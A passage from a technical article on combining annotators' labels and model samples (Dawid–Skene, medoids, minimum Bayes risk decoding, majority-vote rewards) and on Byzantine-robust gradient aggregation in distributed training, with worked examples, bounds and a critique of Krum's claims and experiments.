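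4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing, and return the most probable label.

In symbols, step 3 is p(k) ∝ π(k) · ∏ₐ Cₐ(k, ℓₐ), where π(k) is the frequency of label k, ℓₐ is annotator a's answer and Cₐ is that annotator's matrix.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran this loop with two language models as the annotators. It started from 400 human annotations instead of vote shares and stopped when the fit improved by less than 10⁻⁶, or after 100 rounds. Trusted annotations are especially important with only two annotators, because nothing else indicates which one is wrong when they disagree.

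The loop can return a label that no annotator gave, so it is not strictly a selection rule. Suppose 1% of messages are spam and two annotators with 70% accuracy both answer "spam". The odds of spam are then (1/99) × (7/3)², or about 0.055, so the loop returns "not spam". A designer who needs an existing input would have to restrict step 4 to labels that an annotator gave.

Because the loop weights annotators mainly by how much they agree with one another, it can give the highest weights to a majority that shares a mistake. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the loop may also settle on a poor solution because the function it maximizes is not concave. The model assumes that annotators err independently, a problem covered in the later section on testing. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the model also assumes each annotator behaves consistently.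 An attacker can violate this second assumption by answering a thousand easy items correctly and then lying on ten that matter.

Large label sets cause a more practical difficulty because each annotator's matrix has K(K − 1) free entries for K labels. With a thousand labels, that is nearly a million entries per annotator. Simpler models estimate only one accuracy for each annotator.

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods on existing datasets. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with ten annotations per item, Dawid–Skene was right on 92.8% of items and majority vote on 87.8%. On movie reviews, both were right on 94.4%. Weighted and unweighted votes did not differ significantly on any of the other simple tasks, so plurality is a reasonable default when annotators are about equally good.

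### The medoid of structured labels

Voting fails when there are so many possible answers that annotators rarely give the same one. Ten people who translate a sentence will probably write ten different translations, and each gets one vote. *Modeling and Aggregation of Complex Annotations via Annotation Distances* (Braylan and Lease, 2020) replaced exact matches with distances. The designer chooses a distance suited to the task and computes it for every pair of annotations of the same item. The rule then selects the medoid, the annotation with the smallest average distance to the others. If the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones, an annotation's average distance is the share of other annotators who disagree with it, so the medoid is the plurality winner.

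When a measure already exists for scoring predictions against a reference, one minus that score can usually serve as the distance. For highlighted text, the score can be F1, which combines the share of highlighted words that are correct with the share of correct words that are highlighted. For boxes, it can be the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Parse trees and translations also have standard scores. Some translation scores change when the two texts swap places, so Braylan and Lease average the scores from both orders.

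Their example has three English translations of an Urdu sentence. The first and second are 0.433 apart, the first and third 0.859, and the second and third 0.876. The translations' average distances from the other two are therefore 0.646, 0.655 and 0.867. The rule selects the first translation, whose average is slightly lower than the second's and much lower than that of the garbled third.

Edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, suits short transcriptions. Suppose five people transcribe a handwritten surname and no two agree:

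| | martin | marten | mastin | martins | baxter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| martin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 |
| marten | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.00 |
| mastin | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 |
| martins | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2.50 |
| baxter | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.00 |

The medoid is "martin". If the person who wrote "baxter" is hostile, they could attack more effectively by copying someone else's mistake. A second "marten" would win a plurality vote by two to one, but the medoid would still be "martin", with a total distance of 4, compared with 5 for "marten".

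Braylan, Marabella and colleagues tested the medoid on annotations by crowd workers, with an average of five to ten per item. The weighted method in the table places each item's annotations in a space that preserves their distances, pulls those from annotators who seem reliable toward the center, and returns the annotation nearest the center. The next column shows the results when this method also has known answers for 10% of the items. The last column shows the score from using the reference answer to choose the best annotation. Higher scores are better, but the scale differs between tasks.

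| Task | Random annotator | Medoid | Weighted | Weighted, some known answers | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, set J1 | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.246 | 0.292 | 0.493 |
| Translation, set T1 | 0.178 | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.367 |
| Translation, set T2 | 0.166 | 0.228 | 0.241 | 0.266 | 0.355 |
| Patient descriptions in medical abstracts | 0.567 | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.818 |
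| Names in news articles | 0.609 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.821 |
| Boxes in images | 0.570 | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.661 | 0.743 |

The medoid beat a random annotator on all six datasets. It closed about three quarters of the gap between a random annotator and the best available annotation for names in news articles, but only about a quarter on the first translation set, where the best translation was often not the most central one. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues suspect that the skilled translators were in the minority, which would also explain why weighting annotators by agreement made results worse and using known answers improved them.

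Their simulations suggest that, for rankings from annotators of widely varying skill, weighting helps when each item has at least five annotators. With fewer than five, the medoid scored 0.935 and the weighted method scored 0.922. With five or more, the medoid scored 0.960 and the weighted method scored 0.968. The weighted method needs enough shared items to distinguish good annotators from bad ones.

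The choice of distance also matters, and *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) says that how to choose one is an open question. On the T2 translations, a weighted method that compared texts using a language model's representations scored 0.282, while the similar method in the table, which compared overlapping words, scored 0.241.

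### When merging beats selecting

Some structured labels can be merged. If several annotators draw a box around the same dog, combining their corner coordinates gives another box, which may be more accurate than any of theirs. In *Merging Pose Estimates Across Space and Time*, Burgos-Artizzu, Hall and colleagues report that centroids of body position estimates were more accurate than any of the individual estimates.

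When an image contains several dogs, the program must first work out which boxes refer to which dog. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues grouped the boxes by distance and then either selected one box per group or merged each group. Selection scored 0.686 and merging 0.675. When they used the reference answers to group the boxes correctly, merging scored higher, 0.724 to 0.709. A box in the wrong group probably harms merging more, because merging uses every box in the group while selection can ignore it. For passages in medical abstracts, selection scored higher even with correct grouping, 0.735 to 0.690.

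The same trade-off applies to plain numbers. When annotators rated emotion from −100 to 100, the medoid's average error was 14.0 and the mean's was 12.0. On city populations taken from Wikipedia edits, the mean was off by about 21,600 people on average because a few edits were wildly wrong, while the medoid was off by about 4,600. Merging helps when errors are moderate and independent, and the program can identify which reports describe the same object.

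### At most twice the best possible total

Selection can't return an answer that nobody gave. If the only answers had been "marten", "mastin" and "martins", each would have a total distance of 4 to the other two, while "martin" would have a total distance of 3 to all three. This gap is bounded for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality.

Let c be the best possible consensus, whether or not anyone reported it, and let T be its total distance to the n inputs. The average distance from c to an input is T/n, so at least one input x lies within T/n of c. For every other input y, the triangle inequality gives d(x, y) ≤ d(x, c) + d(c, y). Adding this up over the n − 1 other inputs gives

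Σ d(x, y) ≤ (n − 1)·d(x, c) + T − d(x, c) = T + (n − 2)·d(x, c) ≤ (2 − 2/n)·T.

The medoid's total is no larger than x's, so it is always less than twice the best possible total. For three inputs, it is at most 4/3 of the best possible total, and the surnames reach this limit exactly. The bound applies to agreement with the reports, not to accuracy.

Distances made from evaluation scores may violate the triangle inequality. If two annotators each highlight a different one of two adjacent words, their answers are at distance 1 under 1 − F1. An answer that highlights both words is only 1/3 from each, for a total of 2/3. The bound for n = 2 would imply that no consensus can have a lower total distance than the better input, but this answer does, since either input has a total of 1.

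Rankings satisfy the inequality under the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The Kemeny rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to those submitted. Suppose six answers deserve the order ABCDEF, and each of three judges swaps one pair of neighbors: the first swaps A and B, the second C and D, and the third E and F. Any two judges' rankings are then 2 apart, so each has a total distance of 4, while ABCDEF has a total of 3. Extending the pattern to n judges and 2n answers gives a ratio of 2 − 2/n, so the bound cannot be improved.

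Finding the Kemeny ranking exactly can be very slow. Earlier work showed that the problem is NP-hard for any even number of rankings from four upward, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, and *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) extends this result to three rankings. The problem is easy for two rankings because, as *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) explains, each pair they order differently adds one disagreement whichever way the consensus orders it, so both submitted rankings are optimal.

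*A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) uses the triangle inequality to avoid the search, since choosing the best submitted ranking requires only the distances between submissions. The fast methods that construct a new ranking don't necessarily have a better guarantee. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) lists a factor of two for minimizing the total difference in positions, and four for Copeland's method, which orders candidates by their head-to-head results. These factors describe worst cases, so such methods may do better on typical data.

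### Choosing one written answer from many

A language model can supply all the reports by answering the same question several times. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the answer with the highest average similarity to a sample of answers. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that this amounts to choosing the medoid, with similarity in place of distance.

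The medoid can differ from the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.2 and eight paraphrases of another with probability 0.1 each. If the paraphrases have similarity 0.8 to one another and 0 to the first answer, the expected similarity to a fresh sample is 0.2 for the first answer and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 for each paraphrase. The medoid is therefore one of the paraphrases, which together have 80% of the probability.

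The candidate answers need not be the same as the answers they are compared with. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) recommends a broad sample for comparison and a narrower set of good candidates to choose from. The output is always one of the candidates. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, an upper limit on the gap to the best achievable similarity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparison answers. Halving that limit takes four times as many comparison answers, and about sixteen times as many comparisons if the same answers are also the candidates.

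For questions with a short final answer, a vote takes less computation. In self-consistency, the model writes several chains of reasoning, and a program extracts the final answer from each and selects the most frequent one. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) describes this as minimum Bayes risk decoding with exact match as the similarity. The program has to treat "0.5" and "1/2" as the same answer, or it will split the vote.

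### Majority votes as rewards

The winning answers can also serve as training data. An older kind of self-training fine-tunes the model on its own chains of reasoning that reached the majority answer. For longer text, where comparing every pair of answers takes a lot of computation, *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) builds consensus into GRPO training.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without known answers by using the vote as a reward. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the provisional label. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the answers, and the next round takes a new vote among the updated model's answers.

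The table gives the average percentage accuracy of single answers before and after training. The first three benchmarks cover mathematics, and GPQA covers science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

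The models trained on the test questions without the answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others. Zuo and colleagues also found that single answers from a trained model could be more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which is possible because the labels can improve as the model does. But Mistral-Nemo's score on AIME started at only 0.8% and fell to 0.

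The method depends on the correct answer being the most common one. When a wrong answer is more common, drawing more samples makes the wrong label more likely. If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.30 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.35, and its other answers are scattered, a vote over 64 samples selects the wrong answer about 70% of the time, and a vote over 1,024 samples does so about 98% of the time.

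Training then reinforces the mistake. Suppose that 16 of 64 answers agree on a wrong result, 10 are correct, and the other 38 are all different wrong answers. Those 38 correctly get a reward of 0, so 59% of the rewards are accurate. But GRPO gives the popular wrong answer an advantage of +1.73 and the correct answer −0.58, the same as the other wrong answers. The popular wrong answer will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round in this way, and uses external tools to check answers before they determine the label.

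*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors training for problems without using outside evidence. It tracks the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the label has changed in recent steps, and intervenes on individual questions. These statistics can show that a label is unstable, but they can't distinguish a stable wrong answer from a stable right one. A tool that can run a calculation is more likely to do so.

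Another remedy is to use more information from the vote than which answer won. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority voting discards the distribution of the other answers. If each answer's reward in the example above were its share of the vote, the correct answer's advantage would be +0.59 instead of −0.58. The leading wrong answer's advantage would be +1.51, so it could still take over, but more slowly. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adds the model's confidence in each word, which may help when the model is more confident in correct reasoning, but not when it is confidently wrong.

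Training first on other material may be safer. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trains the model on relevant tasks from an existing collection before it attempts the target questions. For Qwen3-8B, this outperformed majority-vote rewards on most benchmarks, and following it with majority-vote training gave the best results on all the mathematics benchmarks. A stronger starting model's most common answer is more likely to be correct.

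### When annotators really disagree

Everything so far assumes that each item has a best answer. If six of ten readers find a comment offensive and four don't, a plurality vote labels it "offensive" and the training data omits the four dissenting judgments. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues advise against aggregating when a task is subjective or many different responses are valid. Their experiments score each result against a single reference answer, so they can't measure what is lost by discarding the other answers.

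The alternative is to train on the full label distribution. If the target for "offensive" is 0.6, the usual training loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability of "offensive", and it is smallest at p = 0.6. With the plurality label, the loss is −ln p, so training pushes p toward 1. Averaging one-hot labels is valid here because the model is meant to predict a probability distribution.

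Attackers also affect label distributions differently from plurality votes. If f of n annotators change their votes, they can move any label's share by at most f/n. With two labels, one attacker among ten can shift a target from 0.6 to 0.5, or from 0.9 to 0.8. The second shift doesn't change the plurality label, but the first produces a tie, and one more changed vote would reverse the label.

The case for distributions is weaker when disagreement comes from mistakes. If every annotator misreads one item in five, the average target for the right label is 0.8 even on items with an undisputed answer, and the model learns to be unsure of them. Dawid–Skene probabilities don't have this problem, but they estimate whether a label is correct rather than how many people would choose it. With ten annotators who are each 80% accurate and two equally common labels, a 6–4 split gives the majority label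 a vote share of 0.6 but odds of 4² = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, of being right.

A designer can preserve disagreement while using only existing labels by drawing one annotator's label at random each time an item comes up in training. Over many passes, the average loss is the same as with the full distribution of labels, and every label used has a known source. However, this method makes training noisier, and an attacker's label is drawn in proportion to the attacker's share of the panel.

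Written answers have no such simple average, but a designer can keep more than one. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) extends the medoid to k answers, chosen so that every sampled answer is close to at least one of them. If reviewers split into two camps, setting k = 2 can keep an answer from each, whereas a single medoid must either come from one camp or be a compromise that someone wrote. A small hostile group can get one of its answers selected if they are far enough from the rest, so the method suits panels whose members the designer already trusts.

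## Choosing one gradient with the medoid or Krum

A gradient contains one number for each parameter of a model, showing how the model's error would change if that parameter increased slightly. In distributed training, each worker machine estimates the gradient from a few randomly drawn examples and reports its estimate to a server. The server combines the reports into one vector, multiplies it by a small step size and subtracts the result from the parameters. If the server averages the reports, a single Byzantine worker that knows the others can make the average equal any vector. Selecting the most central report instead can prevent this, depending on whether the selection rule squares the distances between reports.

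### Two attackers against squared distances

The average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the inputs, so a designer might choose a selection rule that returns the input with the smallest total squared distance to the others. This rule always returns the input nearest the average of all inputs, including the attackers', because for any candidate x, the total equals n times the squared distance from x to that average, plus an amount that is the same for every candidate.

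*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes how two colluding workers can exploit this. One sends a distant vector that pulls the average away from the honest workers' vectors, and the other sends a vector equal to the resulting average.

Suppose the gradient has a single entry and five honest workers report 0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.25, which average 1.0. One attacker reports −65, which brings the average of the six values to −10. A second attacker then reports −10, which leaves the average unchanged. The total squared distance to the other values is about 3,630 for −10 and 4,432 for 0.7, the lowest total among the honest values. The server therefore returns −10 and takes a step ten times as long as the honest average would give, in the opposite direction. If the first attacker had reported −6,500, the second could have sent −1,082.5, so the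 attackers can move the result as far as they like.

A lone attacker can't do the same. If the only hostile report is −10, the average of the six inputs is about −0.83, and the nearest input is 0.7, an honest value. One far-off vector among n moves the average only 1/n of the way toward itself, so with three or more inputs the honest ones stay closer to the average. The squared rule therefore tolerates one attacker but fails with two, although a lone attacker can still influence which honest value is selected.

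### The medoid without the squares

The medoid is the input with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the others. For the same seven values, it is 0.95, with a total distance of 77.65, compared with 110 for −10.

The difference comes from how much weight each rule gives to the value at −65. Moving the candidate from 0.95 to −10 brings it 10.95 closer to −65 but about 11 further from each of the other four honest values, so the sum of distances goes up. With squared distances, the same move cuts the contribution of −65 from about 4,349 to 3,025. This reduction of more than 1,300 outweighs the increase of about 605 from all the honest values together.

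The medoid stays near the honest inputs in any number of dimensions, as long as they outnumber the Byzantine ones. Let h be the number of honest inputs and f the number of Byzantine inputs. Take any honest input x, and let R be the sum of the honest inputs' distances to x. If D is the distance from the medoid to x, then

D ≤ 2R/(h − f).

The proof compares the medoid's total distance with that of x. By the triangle inequality, the medoid's distance to an honest input v is at least D minus the distance from v to x. Over all h honest inputs, these distances sum to at least hD − R. The medoid can be closer than x to a Byzantine input, but by no more than D. If B is the sum of the distances from x to the Byzantine inputs, the medoid's distances to them therefore sum to at least B − fD. The total for x is R + B, and the medoid's total cannot be larger, so

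hD − R + B − fD ≤ R + B.

B cancels, which means that it makes no difference how far away the attackers place their vectors. Rearranging what is left gives the bound.

In the example, the honest values' distances to 1.0 sum to 0.7. With h = 5 and f = 2, the medoid must lie within about 0.47 of 1.0 (2 × 0.7/3), and it lies 0.05 away. The proof fails for squared distances because they violate the triangle inequality. For instance, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 sum to only 2.

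The medoid may still be an attacker's vector, but only if that vector lies within the bound.

### The claim that medoids tolerate only one attacker

Some papers on robust training state that a medoid can withstand only one attacker. The introduction to *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* makes this claim about the vector with the smallest sum of distances, although the argument later in the paper uses squared distances. Blanchard and colleagues repeated the claim without mentioning squares in *Brief Announcement*, a short conference summary. In their full conference paper later in 2017, they limited the claim to squared distances, for which it is correct.

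By then the broader version had spread. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) define the medoid with plain distances, then cite Blanchard and colleagues for a proof that it is not Byzantine resilient. That proof doesn't apply to the rule they define. For the geometric median, they use a similar bound from earlier work, under which the geometric median's distance from any point is at most 2h/(h − f) times the largest distance from that point to an honest input.

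Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, give the correct threshold for the plain medoid. They study a softened version that averages the inputs, with weights that fall exponentially as an input's total distance to the other inputs grows. A temperature setting controls how quickly the weights fall, and at zero temperature the rule is the medoid itself. At any finite temperature, including zero, an attacker must control at least ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ of the n inputs to push the output arbitrarily far. With seven inputs, the attacker needs at least four, so the medoid withstands three corrupted inputs.

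In one experiment that appears to contradict this, Xie and colleagues trained a small network with 20 workers and replaced six of the gradients with the negative sum of all the honest ones, multiplied by 10²⁰. They report that the medoid did not tolerate the attack, but in exact arithmetic it would have. The six hostile vectors were identical, so each was far from only the 14 honest vectors, while each honest vector was far from only the six hostile ones. Every honest vector's total distance to the others was therefore less than half of every hostile vector's.

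The likely explanation is numerical overflow. Computing a distance involves squaring differences, and 10²⁰ squared is 10⁴⁰, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If every distance between an honest and a hostile vector becomes infinite, all 20 totals are infinite and the rule has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the first vector in the list. A server can avoid this by rejecting or shortening overlong vectors before computing distances.

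### How Krum works

Blanchard and colleagues also considered searching for the tightest group of n − f inputs, as minimum-diameter averaging does, but the number of groups grows too fast for this to be practical. There are 38,760 ways to choose 14 inputs from 20, and about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 70 from 100. Krum keeps the idea of ignoring the most distant inputs, but it scores each input separately:

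1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of inputs.
2. For each input, find the n − f − 2 other inputs nearest to it.
3. Add up the squared distances to those neighbors. The sum is the input's score.
4. Return the input with the lowest score. If several inputs tie, return the one from the worker with the smallest identification number.

With the seven values from the earlier example, n = 7 and f = 2, so each input has three neighbors.

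| Input | Three nearest inputs | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.3125 |
| 0.95 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.0875 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, 1.1, 1.25 | 0.075 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.95, 1.25 | 0.055 |
| 1.25 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.95 | 0.175 |
| −10 | 0.7, 0.95, 1.0 | 355.4 |
| −65 | −10, 0.7, 0.95 | 11,690.9 |

Krum returns 1.1. Squaring the distances no longer helps the attackers, because −65 is not among the neighbors of any honest value and so doesn't affect the honest scores. The second attacker is close to the overall average but far from every other value, so it gets a very high score.

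Krum chooses 1.1, which is slightly further from the honest average of 1.0 than the medoid's 0.95. The value 1.0 was also available and is more central among the honest values as a whole, but Krum chooses 1.1 because it has three neighbors within 0.15.

It is easy to miscount the neighbors. If a program sorts an input's distances to all n inputs, the first entry is the input's zero distance to itself, so the program has to add the first n − f − 1 entries to include n − f − 2 neighbors.

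Published definitions of Krum also differ. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses the n − f nearest inputs, counting the input itself, which gives four neighbors in the example instead of three. That version selects the input 1.0, with a score of 0.165. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) still uses the original n − f − 2. Anyone comparing two results for "Krum" should check which version each one used.

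### How many workers Krum needs

Krum's original guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of workers and f is the number of attackers. It needs at least five workers to cover one attacker and 23 to cover ten. With 20 workers, it covers at most eight attackers.

The requirement ensures that an attacker's score can't depend only on its distance to other attackers. Suppose there are five inputs and two attackers. Each input is then scored on its distance to only 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 neighbor, so if both attackers send −65, each scores zero. Honest gradients computed on different examples almost never coincide, so their scores are higher and Krum selects −65.

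When n > 2f + 2, every input has at least n − 2f − 2 ≥ 1 honest neighbors, so the score of a hostile vector far from the honest inputs includes at least one large squared distance. An honest vector's score leaves out f + 1 of the other inputs, and at least one of those must be honest because there are only f attackers. Any hostile vector among the honest vector's neighbors is no further away than the honest input left out. Every distance in an honest vector's score is therefore no larger than some distance between two honest vectors, and a hostile vector can win only if its score is at least as low as every honest vector's.

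The requirement may be stricter than necessary. A hostile vector can have at most f − 1 hostile neighbors, because it isn't its own neighbor. With n = 2f + 2, each input has f neighbors, so a hostile vector has at least one honest neighbor and can't be selected if it is arbitrarily far away. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it divides by n − 2f − 2, which is zero here. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the limit could be improved. The version in *Fixing by Mixing*, which keeps one more neighbor, has a guarantee whenever f < n/2.

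In all of these limits, f counts every worker whose vector contains any corrupted entry. If 20 faulty network links each corrupt one entry of a different worker's gradient, all 20 vectors are Byzantine. Xie and colleagues prove that no selection rule is safe against faults spread out this way.

### What the guarantee says about direction

A training step doesn't need an exact gradient. A short step against any vector less than 90 degrees from the true gradient reduces the error. Blanchard and colleagues therefore ask whether a rule's output points broadly along the true gradient, and they call a rule (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions.

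The first concerns the output's average direction. If g is the true gradient and F is the rule's output, then

⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0,

where E F is the expected output over the random draw of training examples, the angle brackets denote the inner product, and α is less than 90 degrees. The second condition limits the output's size. The average values of ‖F‖², ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴ must stay below limits set by the corresponding averages for honest gradients, so that occasional huge steps can't undo the progress.

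Krum meets the first condition if its expected output lies within a distance r of g, with r smaller than ‖g‖. An error of length r reduces the inner product by at most r‖g‖, leaving at least ‖g‖² − r‖g‖. Setting sin α = r/‖g‖ puts this in the required form. For example, if r is half of ‖g‖, α is 30 degrees and the expected output is at most 30 degrees from the true gradient.

Krum's guarantee holds in expectation, so it may still return a vector that points the wrong way in a given round. The proof also assumes that honest workers draw their examples independently from the same data and that their gradients are correct on average. It doesn't cover heterogeneous data, where honest workers' gradients differ for reasons other than chance.

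### How much noise the guarantee allows

Blanchard and colleagues write the expected squared distance from an honest gradient to the true one as dσ², where d is the number of parameters and σ² is the average variance per parameter. The typical length of an honest gradient's error is then √d·σ. Their proof shows that Krum's expected output is within η√d·σ of the true gradient, where

η² = 2[n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)].

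The directional guarantee therefore holds only if η√d·σ < ‖g‖. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses this as a limit on the ratio of the gradient's variance to its squared norm. The noise that workers add for privacy increases this variance, which makes the condition harder to meet.

With seven workers, two of them attackers, the true gradient must be more than η ≈ 7.3 times as long as the typical honest error. η rises quickly with the number of attackers, f. It grows roughly with √n when f is fixed, and in proportion to n when the attackers are a fixed share of the workers.

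The unsquared medoid satisfies the same definition of resilience. An honest gradient is, on average, at most √d·σ from the true gradient and at most √2·√d·σ from another honest gradient. Putting these averages into the medoid's bound shows that its expected distance from the true gradient is at most c√d·σ, with

c = 1 + 2√2(h − 1)/(h − f).

The bound also limits the medoid's length in terms of the honest vectors' lengths, which satisfies the second condition. For each proof, the table gives the factor by which the true gradient must exceed the typical honest error.

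| Workers | Attackers | Krum (η) | Medoid (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 6 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 28.4 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 59.3 | 5.9 |

These numbers come from proofs and don't show that the medoid performs better in practice. Krum's factor is loose. Even with no attackers it is √(2n), because the proof adds up the possible errors of all the honest workers, although Krum selects only one worker's gradient. Blanchard and colleagues asked whether the factor could be reduced. The table does show that the plain medoid is resilient to more than one attacker under the definition they introduced.

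Larger batches make the condition easier to meet, since averaging over b examples divides the error by √b. Suppose a model has a million parameters, the true gradient has length 1, and a single example gives an error of 0.01 in each parameter. The total error is then √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10. With 20 workers and six attackers, Krum's proof requires 14.4 × 10/√b to be less than 1, so each worker must process about 20,800 examples per step. The medoid's proof requires about 3,100. If the model had a hundred million parameters, with the same error in each and a true gradient still of length 1, both numbers would be a hundred times larger.

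Krum and the medoid both need some limit on noise, even though the proven factors are pessimistic. In high dimensions, the errors of different workers are usually almost at right angles to one another, so if each error has length 1, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2. Suppose the true gradient has length 0.5 and one worker sends a vector of zeros. The squared distance from zero to each honest gradient is about 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the zero vector is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another. Both methods will then return the zero vector, and the model will not move.

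This can happen without an attacker. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, the server substitutes zeros when a worker sends nothing, so a single crashed machine could stop training once the gradient becomes shorter than the typical error. Leaving that worker out of the round and reducing n accordingly would be safer.

True gradients get shorter as training approaches a minimum, but the noise usually remains. The convergence theorem in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* assumes that the noise condition holds at every point. It also assumes a smooth loss that curves upward far from the origin and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that the noise condition fails near flat points, and they take the theorem to mean that training reaches a region where the gradient is no longer than η√d·σ. Inside this region, attackers can use the noise to bias which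 gradient Krum selects. With 20 workers, six of them attackers, the region includes every point where the gradient is shorter than 14.4 times an honest worker's typical error, which may cover a large part of training.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Krum needs the distance between every pair of inputs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each distance takes computation proportional to d, so the total computation grows in proportion to n²d. Sorting the distances adds a term of order n² log n, which is negligible for any large model. The medoid requires the same distances and about the same amount of computation.

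For 20 workers and a million parameters, the server computes 190 distances, which takes about 190 million squared differences, while averaging takes about 20 million additions. With a thousand workers, the server computes 499,500 distances, which takes about 500 times as much arithmetic as averaging. The coordinate-wise median scales better with the number of workers because, as Xie and colleagues point out, it can be computed in time proportional to nd on average.

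Krum is also harder to run when the model is split across several servers. Each server can compute only part of every distance, so the servers must add their parts together before any of them can identify the selected worker. A coordinate-wise median avoids this step because each server can compute it separately for its own parameters.

### The 2017 experiments

*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) presents both theory and experiments on Krum. The referees' comments on the draft, which the conference published, describe the experiments and their weaknesses. One task was to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images, with a small neural network. Another used spambase, a set of 4,601 emails for training spam filters. Honest workers computed each gradient from only three examples, and in the main test with attackers, 33%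 of the workers were Byzantine.

Krum did much better than averaging when a third of the workers were Byzantine, but lagged far behind it when there were no attackers. The mini-batch size of three probably widened this gap, because averaging reduces noise by combining every worker's examples, while Krum uses three examples per step however many workers there are. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report for the later AggregaThor system, also attributes Krum's slowness to its use of a single worker per step.

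A second experiment measured this cost by comparing errors after 500 rounds as the mini-batch grew. One referee objected that this was too early to judge. Even with mini-batches of 100, near the top of the range tested, 500 rounds use 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. A third experiment tested Multi-Krum, with the number of gradients averaged set to n − f. The same referee pointed out that this choice assumes the designer knows how many attackers there are, and asked for results with other values.

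The most critical referee argued that Krum would be worthwhile only if at least 33% of machines were Byzantine, since averaging seemed competitive at realistic failure rates. This may be reasonable for mild faults, but one hostile worker in a hundred can ruin an average. The referee also argued that the datasets were too small to need distributed training, an objection that is harder to answer from these experiments.

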